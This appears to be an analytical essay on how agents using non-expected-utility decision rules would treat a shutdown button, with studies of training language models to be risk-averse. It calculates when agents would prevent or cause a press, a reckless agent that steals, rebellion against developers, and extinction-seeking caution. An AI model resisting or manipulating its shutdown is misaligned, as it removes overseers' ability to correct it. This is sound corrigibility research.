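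Over lotteries in general, such an agent violates independence, as Thornley shows with two lotteries. Both yield 1 if shutdown comes early. If it comes late, X yields 6 and Y yields 5, so the agent prefers X. The chance of late shutdown is 20% under X and 80% under Y. Mixing each lottery half-and-half with the same long trajectory, which ends in late shutdown and yields 1 for certain, reverses the agent's preference. Given late shutdown, the mixture with X averages about 1.8 and the mixture with Y about 2.8.

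Ignoring how likely each length is also makes these agents reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. After working, it has a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100, compared with 1% after stealing. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether or not it stays on. Thorstad compares such agents to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they would be richer without having paid. He argues that the loss in performance can grow without limit as the rewards for a longer run increase. Thornley accepts that recklessness is a drawback, but replies that people can shut such an agent down and retrain it to care about whatever it neglected, such as not stealing.

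## Weighted utility and disappointment aversion

Two well-known rules give up independence but keep betweenness, the axiom that any mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. Under weighted utility, some outcomes count for more than their probabilities alone would imply. Under disappointment aversion, an outcome counts for more if it is worth less than the lottery as a whole. Both rules allow Allais's choices. Neither gives an agent a reason to leave its shutdown button alone, because betweenness implies Better Chances.

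### Weighted utility

HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* traces weighted utility to a 1979 paper by Soo Hong Chew and K. R. MacCrimmon, which Chew developed further in 1983. Each outcome has a utility u and a positive weight w. If a lottery L gives its outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its value is

V(L) = (p₁w₁u₁ + p₂w₂u₂ + …) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

If all the weights are equal, they cancel and the formula gives expected utility. The weight also cancels when there is only one possible outcome, so the value of a certain outcome is its utility.

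This special treatment of sure things is what accommodates Allais. Suppose an agent's utility is simply the number of dollars it wins, and it gives a weight of 2 to winning nothing and 1 to every other outcome. The four lotteries are then worth:

| | Expected dollars | Value with weight 2 on $0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2,409 | 2,385 |
| Lottery 2 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | 825 | 494 |
| Lottery 4 | 816 | 492 |

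The agent prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 and Lottery 3 to Lottery 4, as many people do. The extra weight on getting nothing lowers the value of Lottery 1 but not Lottery 2, which always pays something. It lowers the values of Lotteries 3 and 4 by almost the same proportion, since their chances of paying nothing are 67% and 66%, so Lottery 3 remains slightly more valuable.

HET Website explains that in the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, the lines of equal value would all meet at a single point if extended. That point lies outside the triangle, so the lines never cross at a real lottery, and the agent's preferences satisfy Transitivity.

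### Disappointment aversion

*A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (Gul 1991) allows Allais's choices by adding just one parameter, β, to expected utility. In the theory, people compare what they get with what they could expect, as measured by the value of the lottery itself. Outcomes above that value are elating and outcomes below it are disappointing. If β is positive, disappointing outcomes get extra weight. If β is zero, the rule is expected utility, and if β is between −1 and 0, the agent seeks elation and gives disappointing outcomes less weight.

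Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, write the rule as a weighted average. The value of a lottery is the number v that satisfies

v = (G + (1 + β)B) / (1 + βq)

Here G is the part of the lottery's expected utility that comes from outcomes better than v, B is the part from all other outcomes, and q is the total probability of those outcomes. Since v determines how the outcomes are grouped, it appears on both sides of the equation, but only one value of v solves it.

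Gul's model covered only monetary outcomes. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, extended it to outcomes of any kind, which an agent that ranks trajectories needs. They also proved that v is the level at which

expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment

Expected elation is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds v, counting outcomes below v as zero, and expected disappointment is the average shortfall, counting outcomes above v as zero. For the test lottery with β = 1, v is 3.33. The good outcome is 6.67 above v and has probability 0.8, so expected elation is 5.33. The bad outcome is 13.33 below v and has probability 0.2, so expected disappointment is 2.67, half the expected elation.

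With β = 1, this rule gives the same values for Allais's four lotteries as the table above, because $0 is the only disappointing outcome in any of them. The two rules differ in general because weighted utility attaches a fixed weight to each outcome, while under Gul's rule the same outcome can be disappointing in one lottery and elating in another. In the running example, shutting down is worth 0, which is disappointing if the agent has good prospects but a relief if it has bad ones.

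### Why these agents manipulate the button

These theories were not written with shutdown buttons in mind, but their formulas determine what such an agent does at one. Let W(P) and W(U) be the average weights of the outcomes in P and U. If the chance of a press is r, the weighted-utility formula rearranges to

V(r) = λV(P) + (1 − λ)V(U), where λ = rW(P) / (rW(P) + (1 − r)W(U)).

The value of the mixture is thus an average of the values of P and U, in which P's share is λ instead of r. The odds corresponding to λ are the odds of a press multiplied by a constant:

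λ/(1 − λ) = (r/(1 − r)) × (W(P)/W(U)).

As the chance of a press rises, λ therefore rises too, and the value moves monotonically from V(U) towards V(P). The agent chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U. It is indifferent among the three actions only if it values U and P equally.

Under disappointment aversion, the weights change with the value of the mixture, so the proof is different. For any lottery and any level v, let S be the expected elation minus (1 + β) times the expected disappointment, both measured relative to v. S falls as v rises and reaches zero when v equals the lottery's value. At any given v, S for a mixture of P and U is the average of S for P and S for U, weighted by the chances of a press and of no press.

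Suppose the agent prefers U to P, and let v be the value of some mixture of them. Then v is below the value of U and above the value of P, so S is positive for U and negative for P. Raising the chance of a press gives more weight to the negative value, which pushes the average of S below zero. This means v is too high for the new mixture, which is worth less than the old one. An action is therefore worth less to the agent the more likely it makes a press, so the agent chooses Prevent. If it prefers P, the same argument leads to Cause.

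This proof extends to the whole class of betweenness rules that Dekel described. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives the general form, in which the utilities of outcomes may depend on v, the value being solved for. At any fixed v, the difference between the two sides of the equation for a mixture is again an average of the differences for the lotteries in it, and each lottery's difference changes sign only at that lottery's value.

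Allais's choices depend on a third component, the large chance of nothing in Lotteries 3 and 4. Prevent, Leave and Cause contain only U and P, so those choices do not carry over to the button.

### The test lottery

Suppose a weighted-utility agent gives a weight of 2 to the bad outcome of the test lottery and 1 to the other outcomes. For this agent, carrying on is worth

(0.8 × 10 − 2 × 0.2 × 10) / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 4/1.2 ≈ 3.33,

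compared with 6 under expected utility. The table gives the value of each press chance that occurs in the two test states, along with the corresponding figures for a disappointment-averse agent with β = 1.

| Chance of a press | Expected utility | Weighted utility | Disappointment aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.40 | 3.05 | 2.81 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.82 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
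| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three agents choose Prevent in both states. In the second state, the weighted-utility agent values Prevent, Leave and Cause at about 1.82, 1.13 and 0. It ranks Cause last even though Cause makes the outcome certain and the agent's rule can favour certain outcomes.

The disappointment-averse agent also values carrying on at 3.33, but it values every uncertain mixture less than the weighted-utility agent does. As long as a mixture is worth more than 0, shutting down counts as a disappointment and gets extra weight too.

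Caution does reduce how much utility these agents would give up to manipulate the button. In the first state, the weighted-utility agent would choose Prevent even if doing so lowered the utility of every outcome by up to 1.23, assuming the weights stay the same. The limit is 1.56 for the disappointment-averse agent and 2.4 for the expected utility maximizer. In the second state, the limits are 0.69, 0.57 and 1.2, in the same order.

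### The shifting condition

Neither rule satisfies the shifting condition in general. The weighted-utility agent is indifferent between the test lottery and a sure 3.33. Suppose each option also includes a 50% chance of 0, as in Thornley's illustration of the condition. An option with a 10% chance of the sure amount and a 40% chance of the test lottery is then worth 1.79, while one with chances of 30% and 20% is worth 1.73, but the condition requires the two values to be equal. The disappointment-averse agent violates the condition in the same way, with values of 1.22 and 1.17.

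The proof of the First Theorem, however, exchanges only trajectories that differ in the action taken at the button. Gul's rule always allows this exchange, and weighted utility allows it if equally good outcomes have equal weights. Both kinds of agent then meet every condition the proof uses, provided they look one step ahead and don't care about manipulation as such. They are the clearest examples of non-expected-utility agents to which the theorem's conclusion fully applies.

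Thornley finds it hard to see how violating the shifting condition could keep an agent from manipulating its button, but weighted utility offers one way if the weights are not equal across actions. Suppose the bad outcome has a weight of 6 after Prevent and 2 after the other actions, as if the agent took a failure more seriously when it had interfered with the button. The agent then values Prevent, Leave and Cause at −1.89, 1.82 and 0.39 in the first state, and at −1.33, 1.13 and 0 in the second, so it chooses Leave in both.

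This agent still satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because that condition compares trajectories that are certain, and their weights cancel. The agent avoids Prevent only when there is a risk. If carrying on were sure to yield +10, the extra weight would make no difference and the agent would choose Prevent. Training would also have to attach the extra weight to every form of interference, and Thornley sees the same difficulty in training an agent to dislike manipulation. Multiplying every weight after Prevent by the same factor would achieve nothing, because the factor cancels in the formula.

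### From preventing a press to causing one

A stronger aversion to disappointment eventually reverses the agent's choice. The table shows what happens in the first test state as β increases.

| β | Value of carrying on | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.40 | 3.00 | 0.60 | Prevent |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.81 | 1.25 | 0.21 | Prevent |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Prevent |
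| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no preference |
| 5 | −2.00 | −1.89 | −1.33 | −0.36 | Cause |

Leave always ranks in the middle or ties. With weighted utility, the reversal comes at the same point, when the bad outcome has a weight of 4.

In Bellini and colleagues' interpretation, a disappointment-averse agent values a lottery at what its expected utility would be if an adversary could multiply the odds of any one event by 1 + β. The odds of the bad outcome in the test lottery are 1 to 4. With β = 1 they become 1 to 2, and with β = 3 they become even, so carrying on is worth no more than shutting down.

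Their method for measuring β also predicts whether an agent will choose Prevent or Cause. It finds the chance of success at which the agent is indifferent between a gamble on two outcomes and a sure outcome halfway between them in utility. This chance is (1 + β)/(2 + β), whatever the two outcomes are. In the test lottery, shutting down is halfway between +10 and −10, so an agent chooses Prevent if its chance of success is above this figure and Cause if it is below. An agent with a 60% chance of success switches to Cause once β exceeds 0.5, whereas one with a 90% chance switches only once β exceeds 8. Elation seeking has the opposite effect. At a 40% chance of success, an expected utility maximizer chooses Cause, but an agent with β = −0.5 values carrying on at 1.43 and chooses Prevent.

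A small penalty for manipulation would deter a weighted-utility agent only if the designer set the weight close to the point of indifference. For example, if either kind of manipulation lowers every outcome by 0.1 in the first state, the agent chooses Leave only when the weight on the bad outcome is between about 3.77 and 4.17. This narrow range depends on the agent's chance of success, which will change from one task to the next. Under Gul's rule, no value of β produces indifference if U stochastically dominates P, because the rule strictly respects dominance.

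An agent may also acquire this attitude to risk without anyone choosing it. Bellini and colleagues studied a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a running estimate of a random reward rises after a good surprise (a reward above the estimate) and falls after a bad one. If bad surprises move the estimate 1 + β times as much as good ones of the same size, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the estimate converges to Gul's value. For the test lottery, it settles at 3.33 if bad surprises count twice as much as good ones, and below 0 if they count more than four times as much. The theorem covers repeated samples of a single reward, not decisions about a shutdown button. But if an agent acted on values learned in this way, the relative weight of bad and good surprises could determine whether it tried to prevent a button press or cause one.

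## Risk-weighted agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes

Weighted utility and disappointment aversion both rank a mixture of two lotteries between the two. Under risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, an agent can prefer carrying on to shutting down and still rank some mixtures of the two below both. Such an agent violates Better Chances, so the First Theorem no longer predicts its behavior. It still manipulates its shutdown button, but whether it prevents or causes a press depends on how much its actions can change the chance of a press.

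### Building up from the worst outcome

Buchak proposed the rule in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as an account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose. To value a lottery, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which it is sure to get at least. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. If the outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best, the lottery's value is

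u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The risk function r never decreases as probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives expected utility. If r is convex (its graph curves upwards), an uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* uses r(x) = x² as its example, which makes an even chance of 100 or 0 worth 25 instead of 50. Non-convex functions can give extra weight to good or extreme outcomes, and they lead to different behaviour at the shutdown button.

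A convex r can fit Allais's choices. If utility equals dollars and r(x) = x^1.3, Lotteries 1 to 4 are worth about 2,393, 2,400, 592 and 590, so the agent prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 and Lottery 3 to Lottery 4. Not every convex r produces this pattern. With r(x) = x², the agent still prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 but also prefers Lottery 4 to Lottery 3.

Expected utility theory accounts for how much an agent values each outcome and how likely it thinks each one is. Buchak adds a third attitude, how much weight the agent gives to what happens if things go badly, compared with what happens if they go well. Two people might agree about the value and probability of every outcome, yet one might care more about securing a decent minimum. Buchak considers both rational. She argues that the standard arguments for expected utility are too weak to exclude the more cautious person, and that no finer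 description of the outcomes turns that person into an expected utility maximizer.

Buchak's rule violates betweenness, and this violation is what matters at a shutdown button. Bottomley and Williamson, in *Rational risk‐aversion*, treat betweenness as a requirement of rationality, so they object to the rule and defend a form of weighted utility instead. If they are right, an ideally rational agent would not behave as described below, but a trained agent still could, since training need not produce ideal rationality.

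### Why Leave is never the best choice

How a risk-weighted agent behaves towards its shutdown button follows from Buchak's formula, though the short derivation here is not in her work. Let t be the probability that the button is not pressed. (From here on, r stands only for the risk function.) An action then gives the agent U with probability t and P with probability 1 − t.

For any level of utility, the chance that the mixture reaches it is t times the chance that U does, plus 1 − t times the chance that P does. This chance is linear in t, so applying a convex r to it gives a convex function of t. The agent multiplies each of these functions by the size of the corresponding improvement and adds the results. Because the sizes are positive, the sum is also convex. The value of the mixture is therefore a convex function of t, and so of the chance of a press.

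A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The chance of a press after Leave lies between the chances after Prevent and Cause. Leave is therefore worth no more than a weighted average of the other two, and so no more than the better of them. If r is strictly convex, as x² is, and U and P differ in their chance of reaching at least one level, Leave is worth strictly less than that average, so it cannot tie for best.

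The result also covers agents that are indifferent between U and P. In the test lottery, carrying on is worth 2.8 to an agent with r(x) = x². Suppose its designers therefore raise the value of shutting down from 0 to 2.8. A mixture is then worth

2.8 − 5.12t(1 − t).

In the first test state, Prevent and Cause are both worth 2.34 and Leave is worth 1.52. In the second, Cause is worth 2.8, Leave 1.72 and Prevent 1.52. The agent has a reason to interfere with the button in both states because it dislikes not knowing whether it will be stopped.

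### The test lottery

Now return shutdown to its original value of 0. The worst outcome is −10. The agent gets at least 0 with probability 1 − 0.2t and gets +10 with probability 0.8t. With r(x) = x², the value of an action is

−10 + 10(1 − 0.2t)² + 10(0.8t)² = −4t + 6.8t².

The agent values shutting down for certain (t = 0) at 0 and carrying on for certain (t = 1) at 2.8, so it prefers to carry on.

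| | Chance of no press | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state: Prevent | 90% | 5.40 | 1.91 |
| First state: Leave | 50% | 3.00 | −0.30 |
| First state: Cause | 10% | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| Second state: Prevent | 50% | 3.00 | −0.30 |
| Second state: Leave | 30% | 1.80 | −0.59 |
| Second state: Cause | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent chooses Prevent in the first state and Cause in the second. The second choice is the opposite of what the First Theorem would predict. The agent would rather keep running than shut down, but Prevent leaves a 50% chance that the button will be pressed, and the agent prefers certain shutdown to that uncertain prospect.

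Adding a 1% chance of carrying on to an otherwise certain shutdown brings a 0.2% chance of losing 10 and a 0.8% chance of gaining 10. The agent counts the chance of loss at almost double, which lowers the value of the mixture by 0.040. It squares the chance of gain, which makes it tiny and adds only 0.0006, so the mixture is worth less than certain shutdown. The good outcome gets substantial weight only once it is likely. The value of the mixture therefore falls until the chance of carrying on reaches about 29%, then rises, and becomes positive at about 59%.

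Under the formula, the agent prefers Prevent to Cause exactly when the chances of no press after the two actions add up to more than about 0.59. They add up to 1.0 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. If Cause left a 5% chance of no press in the second state, the agent would still choose it, but at 10% the agent would switch to Prevent. Making the button harder to block, without otherwise changing the agent, could therefore turn an agent that prevents presses into one that causes them.

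A small penalty will not always deter either kind of manipulation. Lowering the utility of every outcome by a fixed amount lowers the risk-weighted value by the same amount, so the agent would accept a penalty of up to 2.21 to choose Prevent over Leave in the first state. That is nearly the 2.4 that an expected utility maximizer would accept, and well above the limits for the weighted-utility agent (1.23) and the disappointment-averse agent (1.56). Caution makes this agent hard to deter because Leave is near the bottom of the curve. In the second state, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.59 to cause a press.

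The choices change as r becomes more convex:

| Risk function | Value of carrying on | First state: Prevent | First state: Leave | First state: Cause | Choice in first state | Choice in second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6.00 | 5.40 | 3.00 | 0.60 | Prevent | Prevent |
| x^1.5 | 4.31 | 3.53 | 1.07 | −0.07 | Prevent | Prevent |
| x² | 2.80 | 1.91 | −0.30 | −0.33 | Prevent | Cause |
| x³ | 0.24 | −0.75 | −2.07 | −0.58 | Cause | Cause |
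| x⁴ | −1.81 | −2.79 | −3.18 | −0.78 | Cause | Cause |

With r(x) = x³, the agent slightly prefers carrying on but causes a press in both states. Buchak might regard that much caution as unreasonable. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, cites her suggestion that a person can reasonably care five times as much about the bottom half of possible outcomes as about the top half, but not much more. The ratio is 3 for x² and 7 for x³, so a reversal between the two test states falls within the limit she suggests.

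### Can expected utility redescribe these agents?

If a risk-weighted agent were really an expected utility maximizer under another description, the First Theorem might apply to it after all. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) that such a description exists. He attaches utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that led to it, so that winning $50 by a safe choice is a different outcome from winning $50 by a gamble. To find the new utility, he takes the weight that the outcome receives under Buchak's rule, divides it by the outcome's probability, and multiplies the old utility by the result. For Prevent in the second test state, this gives:

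| Outcome | Probability | Weight under r(x) = x² | Factor | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10% | 19% | 1.9 | −19 |
| 0 | 50% | 65% | 1.3 | 0 |
| +10 | 40% | 16% | 0.4 | 4 |

The ordinary expected value of the new utilities is −0.3, the same as before. The method works for every act, so the redescribed agent makes all the same choices.

Buchak had objected that earlier redescriptions were either inconsistent or so flexible that they could fit almost any preferences. She grants that Pettigrew's version avoids both faults, but still objects that its new utilities do not measure anything recognizable. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities should make no difference, and under her rule it doesn't. But if we add 10 to each utility in the table, Pettigrew's new utilities become 0, 13 and 8. Shutdown then ranks above the best outcome instead of below it, although the agent's preferences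 have not changed. She concludes that the new utilities mix two attitudes that her own theory keeps separate.

Pettigrew maintains that people do care how an outcome comes about. Someone who must choose whether to shoot a man, knowing that others will shoot him anyway, can reasonably consider the death worse if they do the shooting themselves. He sees no reason to limit this effect to morally significant acts. The example supports his claim that utilities can depend on acts, but it does not resolve the worry about an arbitrary constant changing their order.

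The theorem still fails for this agent after redescription. In the second state, the good outcome has a new utility of 4 after Prevent and 2.4 after Leave. The unpressed lottery as a whole is worth −0.6 after Prevent and −1.96 after Leave. Thornley's proof begins by treating the unpressed lotteries after different actions as equally good, which is not true for the redescribed agent. The agent now satisfies Better Chances but still chooses Cause.

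Pettigrew's second argument concerns accuracy. Suppose a fair coin decides two bets: one pays 100 on heads, the other pays 100 on tails, and each otherwise pays nothing. Declining to bet is worth 50. An expected utility maximizer values all three options at 50, while an agent with r(x) = x² values each bet at 25 and declining at 50. However the coin lands, the squared differences between these values and the actual payoffs add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second, so the second agent's estimates are worse. Buchak replies that this shows only that the set of estimates is dominated, not that the agent will ever choose a dominated option. The argument counts against her rule only if the value an agent gives an act is meant to estimate how well the act will turn out.

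### Gambles in the background

Predictions about a risk-weighted agent also depend on what else it is uncertain about. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that Buchak's theory officially applies to complete descriptions of how things might turn out, while the outcomes in the Allais paradox are just sums of money. They find that one natural way of completing those outcomes makes her model risk-seeking in the Allais gambles.

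A calculation for the test lottery shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, an independent coin toss will add 100 to its utility or take 100 away. If an action had a chance s of reaching some level in the test lottery, it now has a chance ½ + ½s of reaching that level lowered by 100, and a chance ½s of reaching it raised by 100. The squares of these two chances add up to ¼ + ½s + ½s². An expected utility maximizer would use s, and the risk-weighted agent used s² before the toss was added. The action's value is therefore −50 plus the average of its expected utility and its earlier risk-weighted value.

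In the second state, Prevent is now worth −48.65, Leave −49.39 and Cause −50. The agent switches from Cause to Prevent because of a coin toss that it cannot influence and that is unrelated to the button. Leave is still not the best choice, because the convexity argument holds whatever other outcomes the mixture contains. Uncertainty about the agent's wider circumstances therefore does not change the prediction that it will manipulate the button, but may change whether it is predicted to choose Cause or Prevent.

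### Caution from curved utility

People often call an agent risk-averse if it prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A convex r can produce this preference, but the usual explanation is that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. To distinguish the two, Mogensen calls agents with a convex r "risk-avoidant". Unlike an expected utility maximizer, a risk-avoidant agent can turn down such a gamble even if it values every dollar equally.

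An agent with a curved utility function still maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies Better Chances. Suppose the +10 and −10 in the test lottery are amounts of money, and the agent's utility for an amount w is 1 − e^(−αw). This function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and a higher α means more caution. If α is below about 0.139, the agent prefers carrying on and chooses Prevent in both test states. If α is above that, it prefers shutting down and chooses Cause in both. Unlike the agent with r(x) = x², it never reverses its choice between the two states, because the value of a mixture is still linear in the chance of a press.

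Most recent work on risk-averse AI concerns this second kind of caution. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose training agents to approximate CARA over resources such as money and computing power. Suppose a misaligned agent thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of gaining it the whole universe. If its utility is proportional to resources, it would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar would cooperate for about $394, even if it believed there was only a 51% chance that people would pay.

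A CARA agent's cooperation is cheap to buy because its utility has an upper limit, which makes the universe worth hardly more to it than a few hundred dollars. Buchak's kind of caution would not lower the price nearly as much. An agent with r(x) = x² and utility proportional to resources would value its 50% chance of the universe at a quarter of the universe. This is half the value an expected utility maximizer with the same utility function would place on that chance, but it is still an enormous price for cooperation.

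Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA over rank-dependent rules such as Buchak's partly because CARA agents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a series of trades cannot exploit them in the usual ways. Another reason is that independent background gambles do not affect CARA agents' choices, so a trainer can reward the right choice without knowing what else the agent expects to gain or lose. Such gambles can change a risk-weighted agent's choices, as the coin toss shows.

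The First Theorem would still apply to an agent given CARA training, but the training would make modest payments attractive enough that the agent might not risk losing them by resisting its developers. If the agent would forfeit a payment by interfering with the button, Prevent and Cause become less attractive. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an agent could still rebel if it were confident enough of success.

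Either kind of caution can also give an agent a reason to end a gamble. Mogensen describes an argument by Pettigrew that a very risk-avoidant agent concerned with total human welfare should favour voluntary human extinction, because survival might go terribly wrong. Thornley and MacAskill similarly worry that a CARA agent that values only human welfare might try to bring about extinction to avoid a tiny risk of something worse. They advise companies not to combine CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare. An agent that chooses Cause is also ending a gamble to avoid a worse outcome, though with less at stake.

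### Training language models to be risk-averse

Developers can safely train an agent only on small gambles, but the choices that matter most have enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution carries over from small stakes to enormous ones. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01. They then offered the models choices between a "Cooperate" option, with a higher chance of a modest prize, and a "Rebel" option, with a lower chance of vast resources.

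Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate in about 2% of the situations with the largest stakes. The rate afterwards depended on the method:

| Training method | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of the right choice | 70% |
| Worked examples that include exact ties between options | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

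The caution carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, but even the best-trained models rebelled about a third of the time, which Zhang and colleagues consider far too often for a safeguard.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil the same preferences without showing the models any of the benchmark's menus of gambles. They wrote twelve "constitutions", short sets of first-person statements, such as one declaring that extra resources have steeply diminishing value. A copy of each model responded with a constitution in its prompt, and the model learned to match those responses without the prompt. They trained four models, with between 9 and 31 billion parameters, on 960 open-ended situations.

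The two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers on the original benchmark, while the two Qwen models improved much less. This ranking changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by burying the decision in a longer task or replacing numerical chances with words. The best character-trained Qwen models then made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the benchmark. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more, an unintended effect.

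Both experiments measure caution from curved utility, and one of the benchmark's questions shows how far that is from Buchak's kind. The model, which has $70,000, chooses between two gambles:

- *Cooperate:* an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000.
- *Rebel:* a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000.

A CARA agent with α = 0.01 picks the first gamble, because at these stakes its choice depends almost entirely on the chance of the loss. An agent with r(x) = x² and utility proportional to dollars values the first gamble at about $2,500 and the second at about $514,000, so it picks the second, like a risk-neutral agent. A power function would reverse that choice only if its exponent exceeded 23. A model could therefore be strongly risk-avoidant in Buchak's sense and still do badly on this question.

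Another training method comes much closer to her rule. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that adjusts its behaviour to a chosen level of risk, and compares it with collections of models, each with a fixed level. The measure of risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst half. CVaR is a special case of Buchak's formula. For the worst half, r is 0 up to a probability of 50% and then rises in a straight line to 1, so it is convex.

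An agent that ranked its options by the average of the worst half of outcomes would treat the test lottery much as the agent with r(x) = x² does. Carrying on is worth 2 to it and shutting down 0. Prevent, Leave and Cause are worth 0.8, −2 and −0.4 in the first state, and −2, −1.2 and 0 in the second. It too would therefore prevent a press in the first state and cause one in the second. The experiments concern the quality of generated text, so they do not show that a model trained this way would behave like this when faced with a shutdown button, although an agent that applied the same objective to its own future would.

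### Measuring the risk attitudes of existing models

Tests of existing models mostly cannot distinguish the two kinds of caution. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured each model's indifference point, the sure payment it treats as equal to an even chance of a larger or a smaller prize. In one experiment, fifteen OpenAI models chose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Among the full-size models, the indifference point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral.

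In a wider set of tests, including bets for computing power and realistic stories, newer models were generally more consistent and closer to risk-neutral, apparently because they were more likely to calculate expected values. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more cautious than other leading models and its caution varied more with the subject of the choice. Its point of indifference also varied more between repeated runs. The standard deviation was 0.312 tokens, against 0.034 or less for the other three leading models compared.

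Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they used only even chances and did not separate attitudes to risk from the value of additional tokens. GPT-4.1's figure of 7.57 is equally consistent with an agent that values every token the same and has r(0.5) = 0.38, and with a CARA agent that has α of about 0.05 per token. The first agent would always do best by manipulating its button in one direction or the other, and might change direction between states, while the second would obey the First Theorem. Behaviour close to risk neutrality is more informative, because a model that maximizes the expected number of tokens and values each token the same has both a nearly linear r and a nearly linear utility function, at least at even chances.

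In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster assumed that caution comes from curved utility. They fitted a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return, and every model they tested had a positive penalty. Gemma 2 (9B) was among the most cautious and Qwen 3 (14B) among the least. Since the formula has no risk function, any caution of Buchak's kind would show up as curvature.

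Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose, uses one function to convert outcomes into subjective values and another to adjust the probabilities. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik apply the theory in this form to 20 language models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that versions of prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight out of nine models. Losses weighed between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as equal gains, compared with about 2.25 times in the best-known estimate for people. The fit suggests that a single utility curve does not explain all of these models' choices, but it does not establish that their weighting of probabilities is convex.

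A small change to the token experiment would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model is indifferent between 7.57 tokens for certain and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The experimenter then tells it that a coin toss will first decide whether it receives 20 tokens or the option it picked. An expected utility maximizer remains indifferent, because the change adds the same half chance of 20 tokens to both options. An agent with r(x) = x^1.4 is also indifferent in the original experiment, but it now prefers the gamble, which it values at 13.4 tokens, to the sure option, which it values at 12.3.

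## Rank-dependent agents that give extra weight to good or extreme outcomes

*A theory of anticipated utility* (Quiggin, 1982) introduced essentially the same formula that Buchak later defended. Quiggin proposed it as an account of how people choose under risk, and economists now call it rank-dependent utility. Some readers doubted his mathematics, but *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) showed that a small change to the axioms corrects it.

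The formula allows any function r that never decreases. Buchak's cautious agents have a convex r, and for them Leave is never the best choice. If r is concave, good outcomes get extra weight and Leave can be the best choice. People seem to have an r that is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, which gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes.

### Weighting the chance of "this or better"

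Adjusting the probability of each outcome separately, which may seem more natural, can make an agent prefer a gamble to a sure prize that is at least as good as anything the gamble pays. Suppose an agent takes the square root of each probability. In an even chance of $100 or $99, each prize then gets a weight of about 0.71, so the agent values the gamble at about $141 and prefers it to $100 for certain. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, traces the fault to weights that do not add up to 1. Their total jumps when two prizes become equal and merge into one.

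Quiggin's rule avoids this by adjusting the chance of getting a given outcome or anything better. If the adjustment takes the square root of that chance, the gamble is worth $99 plus 0.71 of the extra dollar, or $99.71, so the agent correctly prefers the sure $100.

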